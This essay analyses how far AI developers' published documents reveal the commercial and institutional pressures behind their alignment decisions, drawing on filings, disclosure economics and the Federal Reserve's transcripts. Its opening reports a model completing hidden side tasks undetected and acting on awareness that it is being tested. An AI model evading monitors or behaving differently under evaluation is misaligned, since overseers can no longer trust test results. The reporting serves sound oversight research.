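The system cards contain the evidence behind such a warning. In September, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that in 43% of transcripts from its automated audits, the model's internal signals suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for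 Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimated how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

Anthropic warns in the filing that measurement might get worse and that this could damage its business, but it doesn't say how much worse or in which tests. The cards give the numbers but leave out the warning about the business.

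### How a safety threshold changed in three months

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared successive versions of Anthropic's stock-market filing with the company's safety publications. The two sets of documents differed on whether AI was doubling the pace of Anthropic's progress.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | AI had sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two |
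| 26 October | Registration statement | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had already failed to identify one in time, and "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | The model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company had met the threshold |

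In the second amendment, Anthropic said it had based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Its safety framework allows this because an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one. Zinner therefore thinks the card and the amendment can both be true, since the card is about a single model and the amendment is about the direction of the whole company. Mowshowitz disputes the card's conclusion because METR had estimated a few days earlier that progress had roughly doubled.

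Even if both statements were accurate, the investor filing was far more useful to anyone who wanted to know whether the company had passed its own warning threshold. Two days after the amendment, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only its safety publications would have missed the news.

The change on 2 November also suggests that securities law affects wording. US courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened. Anthropic first wrote that it "may not" notice an acceleration in time, then added that it had already failed to do so. Its lawyers may have insisted on the correction, or the company may have reviewed its record again.

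The amendment offers little evidence. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The material it redacted from METR's assessment includes some of its forecasts, so neither investors nor safety researchers can check them.

### Both sets of documents against the five questions

| Question | System cards and risk reports | Registration statement and amendments |
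|---|---|---|
| What was decided | Safeguards and risk judgements for each model | That the company had met its research threshold; large contracts; the share structure |
| By whom | Usually "we" | Also "we", but with details of who holds the votes and elects directors |
| On what evidence | Many test results, with some redactions in the risk reports | Detailed accounts; for the threshold, forecasts that remain private |
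| Alternatives rejected | Occasionally | Slowing down alone, in general terms |
| Under what pressure | Occasional remarks | Competition, computing costs and government retaliation, seldom tied to a decision about model behaviour |

Even together, the two sets of documents don't show why Anthropic made a particular decision. In the September system card, for example, Anthropic says it adjusted the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 to block fewer harmless requests than those on Fable 5 did at launch. In the filing, it warns investors about competition. Neither passage mentions the other's subject, so a reader who suspects that Anthropic was losing customers over needless refusals can't confirm it from these passages, and any careful developer would want fewer such refusals anyway.

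The company's size makes such connections less likely to appear. About 250 of Anthropic's customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous year, but in the third quarter the company took in $10 million about every 80 minutes. If one of those customers threatened to leave over a refusal rule, the threat might not be material to investors.

### Warnings written as a defence

The section on risk factors, where a company lists what could go wrong, runs to 69,800 words, or about 30% of the filing. Mowshowitz found much of the document repetitive and full of standard language. Length can protect a company by making it harder for investors who lose money to claim they were not warned, but it does not help readers tell remote dangers from those that managers discussed recently.

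Before Anthropic filed, The State of AI, a website about the industry, wrote that the company's lawyers faced a dilemma over how to describe extinction risk. Describing it as bluntly as some Anthropic staff did would give opponents in court a damaging admission, but playing it down would contradict what one of the company's alignment leads had already said publicly.

Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz thinks it considerably played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. If he is right, the pressure to attract investors affected even the document in which Anthropic had to describe the pressures it faces.

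### Investors, the public and the value of liability

The main criticism of the filing as a public document comes from Chakravorti (2026), who argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic counts harm to others only where it might become a cost to the company. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions that workers may lose skills they no longer practise. A doctor's loss of skill would matter to investors only if it led to lawsuits or lost sales.

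Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would cover, among other things, who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He runs a register of AI harms that could supply much of the content, so he has some stake in the idea. The statement would help people affected by AI learn about its harms, but it might not include a company's reasons for accepting them.

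Defenders of securities disclosure can answer that companies take more care over statements they can be sued for, as Anthropic's November corrections suggest. Voluntary reports rarely carry the same legal risk, although SB 53 penalises materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

But liability gives a company a stronger reason to avoid false statements than to volunteer useful ones. The August risk report contained much new and sometimes alarming information that, as Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic "did not have to disclose". Liability could even discourage such reports, since Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes. The risk reports therefore remain a better source than the filing on what the company knows about its models, though the filing is better on money and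 control.

### Filings by other developers

Anthropic's filing has few close equivalents. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that SpaceX's prospectus discloses an agreement under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029. Anthropic thus depends partly on the owner of a direct competitor. The disclosure is useful evidence of pressure on Anthropic, but it does not explain who asked for the July 2025 change to Grok's instructions.

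Suppliers' filings also show how much materiality depends on a company's size, since a contract that the buyer reports separately may not be listed separately in the seller's accounts. Anthropic reports a commitment of about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud service. Cape Fear Advisors found that Google's filings included the arrangement only within a much larger total, and that Amazon's did not list its deal with Anthropic separately either.

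An OpenAI prospectus would offer a better comparison. The company's lawyers were already working on a listing in September, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Companies have to describe material lawsuits in a prospectus, and OpenAI faces several over how ChatGPT treated vulnerable users. It would have to tell investors what the plaintiffs allege, but it could do so without explaining who approved the flattering update or how much users' higher return rate influenced the decision.

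## Theories of disclosure and a test at the US central bank

In 1981 two economists showed that a seller may gain nothing by withholding information, because sensible buyers will assume the worst. If readers treated omissions from an AI developer's system card the same way, outsiders could learn about the pressures on alignment decisions without any new law. But the argument depends on conditions that commercial pressures rarely meet, although test results sometimes do.

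### Why silence can give a firm away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can be vague but is not allowed to lie. If the label gives no number, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. Even a monopolist therefore does best to disclose everything.

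In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but not misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and treats anything the salesman withholds as bad news.

Suppose the quality of firms is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay what they expect a firm's product to be worth. If no firm discloses its quality, buyers value each one at 50. Firms above 50 then gain by disclosing. That leaves silent firms between 0 and 50, which buyers value at 25, so firms above 25 disclose too. The value buyers place on silent firms keeps halving until almost every firm has disclosed, a process economists call unravelling.

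The process stops early if disclosure has a cost. If disclosing costs 15, a firm of quality *t* gains from it only if *t* − 15 is more than *t*/2, the average quality of the firms below it, which is true when *t* is above 30. Firms below 30 stay silent, and buyers value them all at 15. A firm of quality 20 stays silent because it would keep only 5 after paying to disclose. A firm of quality 40 discloses and keeps 25. Buyers overpay for silent firms of quality below 15 and underpay for those above it. At a cost of 50, no firm gains from disclosing.

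The cost of disclosure can be lost earnings as well as a fee. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, calls information proprietary if releasing it could change a firm's future earnings. In the medicine-dose example, the largest customer's complaint is proprietary in this sense because the customer might leave if a system card named it.

### Test scores and commercial pressures

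Even when disclosure costs a firm little, unravelling happens only if outsiders can verify what the firm discloses, know that it has the information, and react if it stays silent.

| Condition | Result of a safety test | A customer's pressure on a refusal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can verify the claim | Often, if they have the test and access to the model | They could check a complaint, but hardly a claim that there was none |
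| Outsiders know the company has the information | Usually, if a law or the company's own framework requires the test | Rarely |
| Outsiders react to silence | Some regulators, watchdogs and large buyers do | Seldom, because nearly every company is silent |

Grossman's example of a verifiable fact is the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world is not verifiable, partly because it is unclear what "best" means. Anyone can repeat IBM's test on hostile prompts, so its score is more like the diamond's weight. A company's statement that it loosened a rule on medical advice alone is closer to the doctor's claim.

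This matters because unravelling starts with the best firms. A company that had faced no pressure would have to say so first to make its rivals' silence look suspicious, but it could not easily prove that no customer had ever complained. Milgrom's basic model assumes the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

Outsiders also disagree about which company is best, whereas every buyer prefers more apples. An investor may like a company that listens to its largest customer, while a patient may prefer one that listens to its medical advisers. A company could therefore expect the same disclosure to please one audience and alarm the other.

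Grossman suggests a warranty for quality that buyers cannot verify. A car maker may be unable to prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. An AI company could promise to compensate patients harmed by its chatbot's answers about doses. That would give the company a reason to be careful, but a regulator would still not learn why the company had changed the rule.

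The condition that outsiders know what the company knows matters especially for commercial pressure. Dye's 1985 model explains why managers can withhold bad news if investors are unsure whether the managers have any news. In an example with 900 firms, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, disclosure costs nothing, and 800 firms know their own quality while 100 don't. The 100 uninformed firms have nothing to disclose and are worth 50 on average. Buyers can't distinguish them from the 200 informed firms below 25, which stay silent and are worth 12.5 on average. Buyers therefore value a silent firm at 25, the average across both groups, so informed firms above that level disclose and those below it don't. If 400 of the firms are uninformed, the cut-off rises to 40.

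Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* likewise concludes that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith's *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (2023) also finds that managers disclose news only if it is good enough, whether disclosure is limited by a cost or by investors' doubt about what the managers know.

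The Midas Project could notice that OpenAI's system cards lacked risk tiers because OpenAI had promised to assign them. No company has promised to list its customers' complaints about refusals. If a card mentions none, there may have been none, or the company may have left them out.

Even an obvious omission does a company little harm if nobody penalises it. The average score of just under 41 on the 2025 transparency index is hard to reconcile with full unravelling, since companies could easily have disclosed at least some of the missing facts. One explanation is that readers have limited time. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the facts, and the salesman presents the most favourable ones. If a company runs 20 tests and readers will look at only five results, it will put its best five in the summary. A careful reader would infer that the other 15 are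 no better than the worst of those five, but would not know how bad they are.

Grossman concluded that when disclosure costs nothing, a law requiring it adds nothing to a ban on lying. But disclosure usually costs something, and he told readers to treat the conclusion with "extreme caution". He also warned that broad disclosure duties encourage sellers to overwhelm buyers with irrelevant facts, which may help explain the length of the risk factors in Anthropic's stock-market filing. Still, he thought disclosure laws might help buyers who don't know what to ask.

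A narrow question might work better for revealing commercial pressure. A legislature could require developers to state each year whether a customer, investor or government had asked them to change a refusal rule, and let a regulator punish false answers. Outsiders would then know that each company had the information, and refusing to answer would be illegal. A "yes" would still not prove that the request caused any change to the rule.

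### Accurate documents that change little

Economic models of disclosure treat the firm's information as worth learning. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, raised a different problem, which is that an organisation's formal structures may have little connection with its daily work. Sociologists call this decoupling. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of these structures because society expects them, and gain legitimacy, resources and stability by doing so. Sarkar and Faik take the idea of institutional logics from the same sociological tradition.

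A developer might set up a safety committee because regulators and business customers expect one. Its system card could accurately describe the committee's members and place in the release process, even if executives always set the launch date before the committee met. The description would reassure readers without telling them how the company decided when to launch. Meyer and Rowan add that such organisations replace inspection and evaluation with "a logic of confidence and good faith". People inside and outside the company would assume, without checking, that the committee did its job.

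OpenAI's missing risk tiers fit this account, since the company published one framework and assessed its models under another. But the company could also have just been slow to update its paperwork. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need to know whether the published framework had affected any release decision.

Behavioural specifications are probably less detached from the work. Companies use them in training, and the largest compliance gap that *SpecEval* found was 20%, so the models mostly followed the published rules. Meyer and Rowan contrast organisations that conform to social expectations with those shaped mainly by the demands of technical production. An AI company has parts of both kinds. Engineers quickly notice a failed training procedure, but an ineffective review committee could go unnoticed for years.

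Outsiders may also learn exactly how a decision was made and still be unable to do anything about it. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford object that people often equate seeing a system with understanding and governing it. They set out ten limits of transparency as an ideal and argue that transparency is inadequate for governing algorithmic systems. *Transparent to whom* (2018) similarly argues that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience.

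If the company in the medicine example published its customer's complaint, a patients' group could understand what had happened. But the group could not order the company to restore the old rule, and its members might have no other chatbot to use. A health regulator with legal authority over the product could do more with the same information.

Publicity alone sometimes works. Meta removed the passages about "sensual" chats with children after Reuters asked about them. But that rule was so shocking that the company had little hope of defending it. A modest change to a dosing rule would attract less attention, and people who learned the reason for it might disagree about whether the change was wrong.

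### When watching experts makes their decisions worse

Outsiders who want to know who made a decision and which alternatives they rejected might ask a company to publish its internal deliberations. Prat (2005), in *The wrong kind of transparency*, showed that this could backfire because experts who know that others are watching may stop using their own judgement and do what observers expect a clever expert to do.

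Prat distinguishes between seeing what an expert does and seeing only the consequences. In one example, a fund manager chooses between large, established companies (blue chips) and small technology companies. Each group is equally likely to do better in a given year. Half the managers are good and half are bad, but they don't know which they are. Good managers' hunches are reliable in years when technology companies do better, but no better than a coin toss in years when blue chips do. Bad managers' hunches are random every year.

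Imagine 80 such managers, 40 good and 40 bad, with half of each group facing a technology year. If they all follow their hunches, 50 choose correctly: the 20 good managers in technology years, 10 of the 20 good managers in blue-chip years, and 20 of the 40 bad managers. Of the 50 managers whose hunch favours technology, 30 are good. Of the 30 whose hunch favours blue chips, only 10 are good.

So if investors can see the portfolios, a manager who buys blue chips looks less able. Managers with a blue-chip hunch then have a reason to buy technology shares instead, and the only stable result is that everyone makes the same choice. Only 40 of the 80 choose correctly, and investors can no longer tell good managers from bad. If investors see only the returns, managers do best by following their hunches, and 50 choose correctly.

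The effect occurs only if one choice is a much stronger sign of ability than the other. If good managers also chose correctly in at least three-quarters of blue-chip years, investors would gain from seeing the portfolios.

A safety reviewer at an AI company could be in a similar position. If outsiders believe the best reviewers find dangers others miss, a reviewer whose advice will become public may recommend a delay even when the tests look fine. Once every reviewer does this, managers learn nothing from their recommendations.

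Prat argues only for limited secrecy. In the model, information about consequences always helps, and the more of it people have, the safer it is to show them the expert's actions too. An expert who copies the fashionable choice is more likely to fail, and visible failures discourage copying. Prat therefore suggests publishing deliberations only once people can judge the results. Sweden, for example, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until officials have put it into effect.

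*Costly transparency* disputes the claim that showing consequences always helps, because some mistakes do much more harm than others. In the medicine example, 950 of the 1,000 test questions were harmless. A reviewer judged by how often the chatbot responded correctly would favour answering, even though one overdose could matter more than hundreds of needless refusals.

### The Federal Reserve after 1993

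The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, provides an unusual test of these ideas. Staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had recorded the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write minutes, and members believed the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The bank soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later agreed to do the same for new ones.

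Researchers can therefore compare meetings where members thought their words would stay private with meetings where they expected publication. Alan Greenspan, the chair, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) modelled how members who care about their careers would behave in public and in private. They tested the model on a dataset of the committee's deliberations, which are more informative than vote counts because members often disagree in discussion and then vote with the chair. They found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chair after the change.

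Their study compares behaviour before and after 1993, when other things were also changing, such as the economy's position in its cycle and the Clinton administration's appointment of more academic economists. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tried to separate the effect of publication from such changes. They reasoned that newer members had more to gain or lose from their reputations, so publication should affect them more than their experienced colleagues. Anything that affected all members equally would not affect the comparison.

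Their main analysis covers four years on either side of the change and the 19 members serving when it happened. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used a statistical model that sorts text into topics. They also separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members present their views of the economy, usually from prepared remarks. In the second, they respond to the chair's proposal on interest rates, mostly without a script.

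| Measure | Average change after 1993 | Extra change for a member with 20 years' less experience |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited, economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers cited, policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Words, policy discussion | +30% | +17% (not statistically significant) |
| Separate statements, policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions, policy discussion | −29% | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting, policy discussion | −1% (not statistically significant) | +3.5% |

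All the changes are percentages of the average before November 1993. Members made longer speeches and asked fewer questions, which suggests that they read from scripts more and debated less. Some of the average fall in the number of statements may be artificial, because the bank began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993 and may have removed short interjections. This editing is less likely to have distorted the comparison by experience.

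Hansen and colleagues found both a benefit and a drawback. In the economic discussion, newer members cited more data and covered a wider range of topics, which is consistent with harder preparation. In the policy discussion, they participated less, kept to fewer topics and were slightly less likely to dissent. The drop in dissent was small, about three percentage points, and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used 70 topics instead of 40. When they applied their method to Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent, they found no significant effect, although the estimate was in the same direction.

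The researchers measured how far each member's topics predicted what colleagues discussed later, to see which effect mattered more. Newer members gained influence after 1993. Their influence on Greenspan at the following meeting rose by 1.6% to 12.4% relative to experienced members, depending on the measure. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity, but they do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

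As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, and almost none of the effects were statistically significant. But the estimated rise in how many numbers newer members cited in the economic discussion was 47.5%, nearly the same as after the real change. That estimate was very imprecise and may be noise, but it makes the 48% in the table weaker evidence of extra preparation than it looks. The drop in questions is better supported, because the false date gave a smaller and statistically insignificant fall.

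The transcripts also contain much that official announcements leave out. The economist Yuriy Gorodnichenko describes an analysis showing that members held systematically different beliefs about how monetary policy affects the economy, and that these beliefs, rather than disputes over data, shaped the actions they preferred. According to *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), the final decision has followed the chair's preference much more closely than any other member's. Comparable records from an AI company could show who opposed a new refusal rule, why, and whether the chief executive usually prevailed.

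### How far the results apply to a company

The study covers one committee of public officials, who were not selling a product. The pressure to conform would probably be stronger in a company, because an employee who contradicts the chief executive in published minutes could lose her job within days, while Federal Reserve governors can serve terms of up to 14 years.

Companies could also move the real discussion out of formal meetings. The Federal Reserve closely follows a federal open-government law that discourages this, although the chair used to visit governors individually before meetings. Those visits are unlikely to explain the results, which became stronger when Hansen and colleagues excluded the governors. A private company faces no similar rule about its product meetings. Executives who expected publication could settle a launch by phone, then hold a short, uncontroversial meeting.

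The five-year delay would be a problem too. If OpenAI had followed the same rule, the minutes of its April 2025 decision on the flattering update would become public in 2030, long after it retired the model. Publishing the minutes earlier would help users and regulators, but would also expose trade secrets and give employees more reason to speak cautiously.

Hansen and colleagues prefer the Bank of England's arrangement. Its interest-rate committee debates freely on the first day of its meeting, and members read out prepared explanations of their positions on the second. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting. Members have to prepare a reasoned case for the record but can still test half-formed ideas in private.

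An AI company could adapt this by having its heads of product and safety sign separate statements of their reasons before a release. It could publish both statements a year later with figures on how the model had behaved, following Prat's advice to wait until people can judge the results. In the medicine example, readers would learn that the head of safety had objected and that staff had proposed keeping the old rule for users under 18. They would learn of the largest customer's complaint only if one of the two executives chose to mention it, knowing that the customer would read the statement.

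## Inferring institutional pressures from organisational records

A signed statement from an executive contains only the reasons the executive chose to give. Sarkar and Faik propose that outsiders infer the other reasons by comparing how the company makes decisions with patterns typical of markets, governments, professions and other institutions. Their method, structural transparency, also covers how the resulting AI systems change those institutions. Unlike informational transparency, which the company provides, structural transparency has to come from an analyst.

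Sarkar and Faik object that alignment researchers usually treat values as belonging to individuals. Researchers can test which values a chatbot reproduces, or add up what thousands of annotators prefer, without learning how those values formed.

### Institutional logics

The method relies on the sociological theory of institutional logics, which are shared sets of beliefs and practices that lead people to see some reasons as sensible and legitimate. Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury (2015), in *The Institutional Logics Perspective*, trace the theory to a 1991 essay by Roger Friedland and Robert Alford. Its followers now distinguish seven institutions, each with its own logic: the family, the community, religion, the state, the market, the profession and the corporation. These logics are ideal types, or simplified models for comparison with real organisations, which usually mix several.

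The table gives four of the logics as Sarkar and Faik reproduce them, with an invented reason for loosening the rule on medicine doses.

| Logic | What makes a decision legitimate | Who has authority | A reason for loosening the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Share price | Activist shareholders | Customers are leaving for a chatbot that refuses less |
| Corporation | The firm's market position | Top management | The launch plan requires it |
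| Profession | Personal expertise | Professional associations | Pharmacists consider standard doses basic information |
| State | Democratic participation | The bureaucracy | The health ministry wants patients to be informed |

The table that Sarkar and Faik reproduce has no column for communities, so analysts have to decide what counts as a community's reason. A request from a patients' group might be one.

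The same action can follow from different logics. Thornton and colleagues describe research on US publishers of higher-education books, which moved from an editorial logic, close to that of a profession, to a market logic. The publishers bought the same number of companies as before, so counting purchases would not have revealed that their meaning and consequences had changed.

### The five components

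An analyst first identifies the logics behind a company's alignment decisions, and Sarkar and Faik offer three ways to do this. In pattern matching, the analyst compares the company with the ideal types, asking, for instance, who can make binding decisions and how the company justifies them. Letting affected communities help set a model's principles would suggest a community logic, while buying preference data from a contractor would suggest a market logic. In pattern deduction, the analyst chooses phrases that indicate each logic in advance and counts them in the company's documents, such as "value for money" for the market or "fairness metrics" for a profession. In pattern induction, the analyst interviews and observes people and derives the categories from what they say and do.

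Next, the analyst works out how the logics relate, and in particular whether the company acts on a value or only talks about it.

The analyst then examines a field that will use the AI system. If the company and the field share the same logic, the system may strengthen it in the field. Universities already compete for students, for example, so a system built on market reasoning could make that reasoning more influential there. Whether that reasoning spreads into teaching depends on the barriers between the two, such as professors' control over the curriculum.

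The fourth component, on demands on the organisation, is the most relevant to institutional pressure. The analyst lists demands from governments, competitors, professions and affected groups, then uses interviews, press releases and other statements to judge whether the organisation absorbed them. If it did, the analyst should find a change in who decides or in what counts as a good reason. However, a logic is not itself a pressure, since managers who already regard higher sales as a good reason may loosen a refusal rule without any customer asking.

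Finally, the analyst links each logic to typical risks and then to harms. A state logic carries a risk of surveillance, which can violate privacy. A market logic carries a risk of market failure, which can increase inequality and make jobs less secure. The analyst reads contracts, usage policies and staffing decisions to see which of these harms are likely in a particular case and which ones other logics might prevent. The table of risks covers the seven standard institutions but not the "safety logic" that Sarkar and Faik also refer to.

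### A value that guides decisions, or one used as rhetoric

When a company that mainly follows a market logic also appeals to safety, Sarkar and Faik ask whether the relationship between the two logics is "hybrid" or "hijacked". It is hybrid if both logics affect the company's criteria, practices and accountability, and hijacked if the company borrows the language of safety to persuade people but still decides on market grounds.

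The analyst first excludes decisions where the other logic could not reasonably apply. The law may bar a company from consulting the public about information that threatens national security, and a community cannot realistically deliberate over the numerical settings of a training run. In those cases, a lack of consultation does not show whether the company is sincere. For the remaining decisions, Sarkar and Faik use three indicators.

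| Indicator | Evidence of a hybrid | Evidence of hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | The value persists over a long period | The company invokes it only on particular occasions |
| Integration | It shapes evaluation, accountability and governance | It affects a few isolated decisions |
| Handling of conflicts | The company has a credible way to settle clashes between the logics | The company cannot explain how it settles them |

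One of their examples of a hybrid is a restaurant that employs disadvantaged young people under a government programme. It has to attract diners, train its staff and fulfil a public contract, and it could not drop any of these aims without becoming a different organisation.

A company's annual filings can provide a durable record, and readers can compare them more easily than scattered press releases. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. But this deletion doesn't show that OpenAI gave safety less weight in any particular decision.

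The idea of hijacking comes from *Logics in Action*, McPherson and Sauder's study of a US drug court, based on 15 months of fieldwork. The court's professionals had four outlooks, which emphasised punishment, rehabilitation, accountability to the community and efficiency. They sometimes argued from a colleague's outlook, and this helped the court reach agreement and get through its work. Borrowing someone else's reasons was therefore not necessarily dishonest. McPherson and Sauder could draw on what people said while negotiating decisions, whereas someone studying an AI company usually has only documents written afterwards.

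### The university tutor

Sarkar and Faik illustrate the method with an invented case. A public university signs a long-term contract for a chatbot that tutors undergraduates. The vendor trains the chatbot partly on the university's records of past student support and controls the preference data, safety principles, benchmarks and future prices. The university can adjust the system prompt and decide who has access. A committee of administrators, technology staff and faculty leaders oversees the project.

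Officially, the chatbot complements human tutors, but internal planning documents mention possible savings on graduate students' labour. The graduate students' association objects to the use of members' past tutoring conversations for training and fears that members will lose work.

Sarkar and Faik identify a professional logic, because tutoring follows principles of good teaching, and a market logic, because the university wants to remain competitive. They classify the relationship as a hybrid. They warn that market reasoning could spread to other parts of the university, for example by encouraging it to sell research services. The graduate students' objections are a community pressure, and Sarkar and Faik would interview students and administrators to find out whether the university responded. They conclude that the faculty members on the committee may protect teaching standards, but nothing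 in the case protects the graduate students' jobs or their rights over the data.

A vendor's safety report would probably cover none of this. The analysis connects the contract, the planning documents and the students' protest, and leads to specific questions for the university. But the evidence for calling the relationship a hybrid is weak.

| Indicator | Evidence that Sarkar and Faik give | Why it falls short |
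|---|---|---|
| Durability | The long-term contract | It shows a lasting commercial relationship, which could outlive any concern for teaching |
| Integration | The market motive for using the chatbot | It shows that market reasoning matters, not that teaching principles changed anything |
| Handling of conflicts | The vendor handles technical issues; the committee has the final say on deployment, within the contract | It divides up the work, but includes no case in which teaching standards prevailed over savings |

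The planning documents are the best evidence of hijacking because they differ from what the university tells the public, but Sarkar and Faik do not weigh them in this part of the analysis. An analyst who did could reasonably conclude that the university was using the language of teaching to justify saving money. That conclusion would also affect the final component, because if the professional logic is mostly rhetoric, the faculty members on the committee offer less protection and lower teaching standards become another harm that nothing prevents.

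Sarkar and Faik also say they identified the logics by pattern deduction. By their own definitions, though, they used pattern matching, because they compared the university with the ideal types and didn't count words. This has little effect on the conclusion, but it suggests that the instructions need to be more precise before other people use them.

### What company records can and cannot show

As of early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a study applying the full method to a real AI company, though several studies had used parts of it or similar reasoning.

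Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, came close to pattern deduction. They counted words in 424 articles published on OpenAI's website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word. The 2024 articles used "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "ethics" and its variants seven times. The article with the most references to ethics announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title included the word.

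These counts are good evidence of how OpenAI prefers to describe its work, but they do not show that safety guided its decisions. During the period they cover, the company released the update that flattered users, despite its testers' doubts. Wilfley and colleagues acknowledge that they studied material OpenAI had chosen to publish.

People also choose words to suit their audience. Thornton and colleagues describe a study of architects who mixed the vocabularies of business, the profession and the state to appeal to different clients. An AI company could likewise write about patients' needs when addressing doctors and about growth when addressing investors. Counting such words would then mostly measure which documents the analyst had collected.

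Interviews can bring out franker reasons than organisational records do. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, used institutional logics to analyse 14 interviews with people who work on AI systems against human trafficking. One interviewee, who worked on software for assessing companies' supply chains, said "the reality is we still need to drive revenue first."

The interviews also show why it is risky to infer a person's reasons from the institution they work in. Three interviewees all wanted to stop exploitation, but their accounts of handling personal data differed. One, an investigator, said they would exploit personal data "as I see fit, regardless of any repercussions". Another, who also worked with law enforcement, considered limits on identifying individuals "completely justified for human rights". The third person's organisation had built a support chatbot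 that required no accounts, collected no internet addresses and had a quick-exit button in case an abuser was watching.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on participants' accounts of their own work and did not observe it. Because they kept participants anonymous, outsiders cannot follow up on the remark about revenue.

Public events sometimes provide evidence not selected by the company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026) discusses the OpenAI nonprofit board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. The post concludes that the nonprofit's control was illusory. This is strong evidence that an investor could influence who ran the company, but it doesn't show whether investors influenced how its models behave.

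### Whether two analysts would agree

The method requires many judgements. Sarkar and Faik list "return on investment" as a sign of a corporate logic and "value for money" as a sign of a market one, but another analyst could easily swap them. Researchers also don't agree on which logics to look for. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) summarises a study based on interviews with 17 people responsible for ethics at technology companies. The study used three logics of its own: meritocracy, faith in technical solutions, and market fundamentalism, under which a company should drop an ethics project that reduces profits.

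Researchers could measure how consistently analysts classify decisions by giving two of them the same records. In a hypothetical test, the analysts classify 20 decisions as hybrid or hijacked and agree on 15. If each had called half the decisions hybrid at random, they would have agreed on about 10, so they have achieved only half of the possible improvement over chance. Sarkar and Faik report no such test, whereas the Stanford transparency index publishes how often its two scorers agreed.

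A broader criticism is that institutional theory has become too flexible. *Uninhibited Institutionalisms* questions its wide scope and quotes scholars within the field who say it "is creaking under the weight of its own theoretical apparatus". With seven logics, their mixtures and extra logics for care, science or safety, an analyst can find one to fit almost any decision. The analyst could reduce this risk by writing down, before reading the records, which findings would count against the classification.

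Sarkar and Faik call the tutoring case only illustrative and say that the method needs a real case study with more attention to evidence. They acknowledge that intentions are hard to infer from what an organisation does. They want future research to explain how the logics of whole institutions enter the reasoning of individuals, which varied so much in the interviews on trafficking. They regard transparency as necessary for accountability but do not claim that it is enough.

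### Other ways to study the same decisions

Sarkar and Faik present their method as a specific form of value-based transparency, an earlier proposal that requires more of developers and less of analysts. Under that proposal, a developer lists the values that matter for a system and the people who use it, defines each one, turns it into something measurable and reports the results. The developer also explains what it chose when the values conflicted.

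The company might list access to health information and protection of people at risk as the values behind its rule on medicine doses. It would report its test results for both and explain why it accepted four unsafe answers. Outsiders could check the figures and criticise the explanation, and patients may care more about the four unsafe answers than about anyone's motives. But the company would write the list of values itself, and it could include "helpfulness" without saying that its largest customer had demanded more of it.

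According to *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, information makes something transparent if a particular audience can get it, understand it and use it for a particular purpose, such as judging how far an organisation respects certain values. A patient and a regulator would therefore need different accounts of the same rule.

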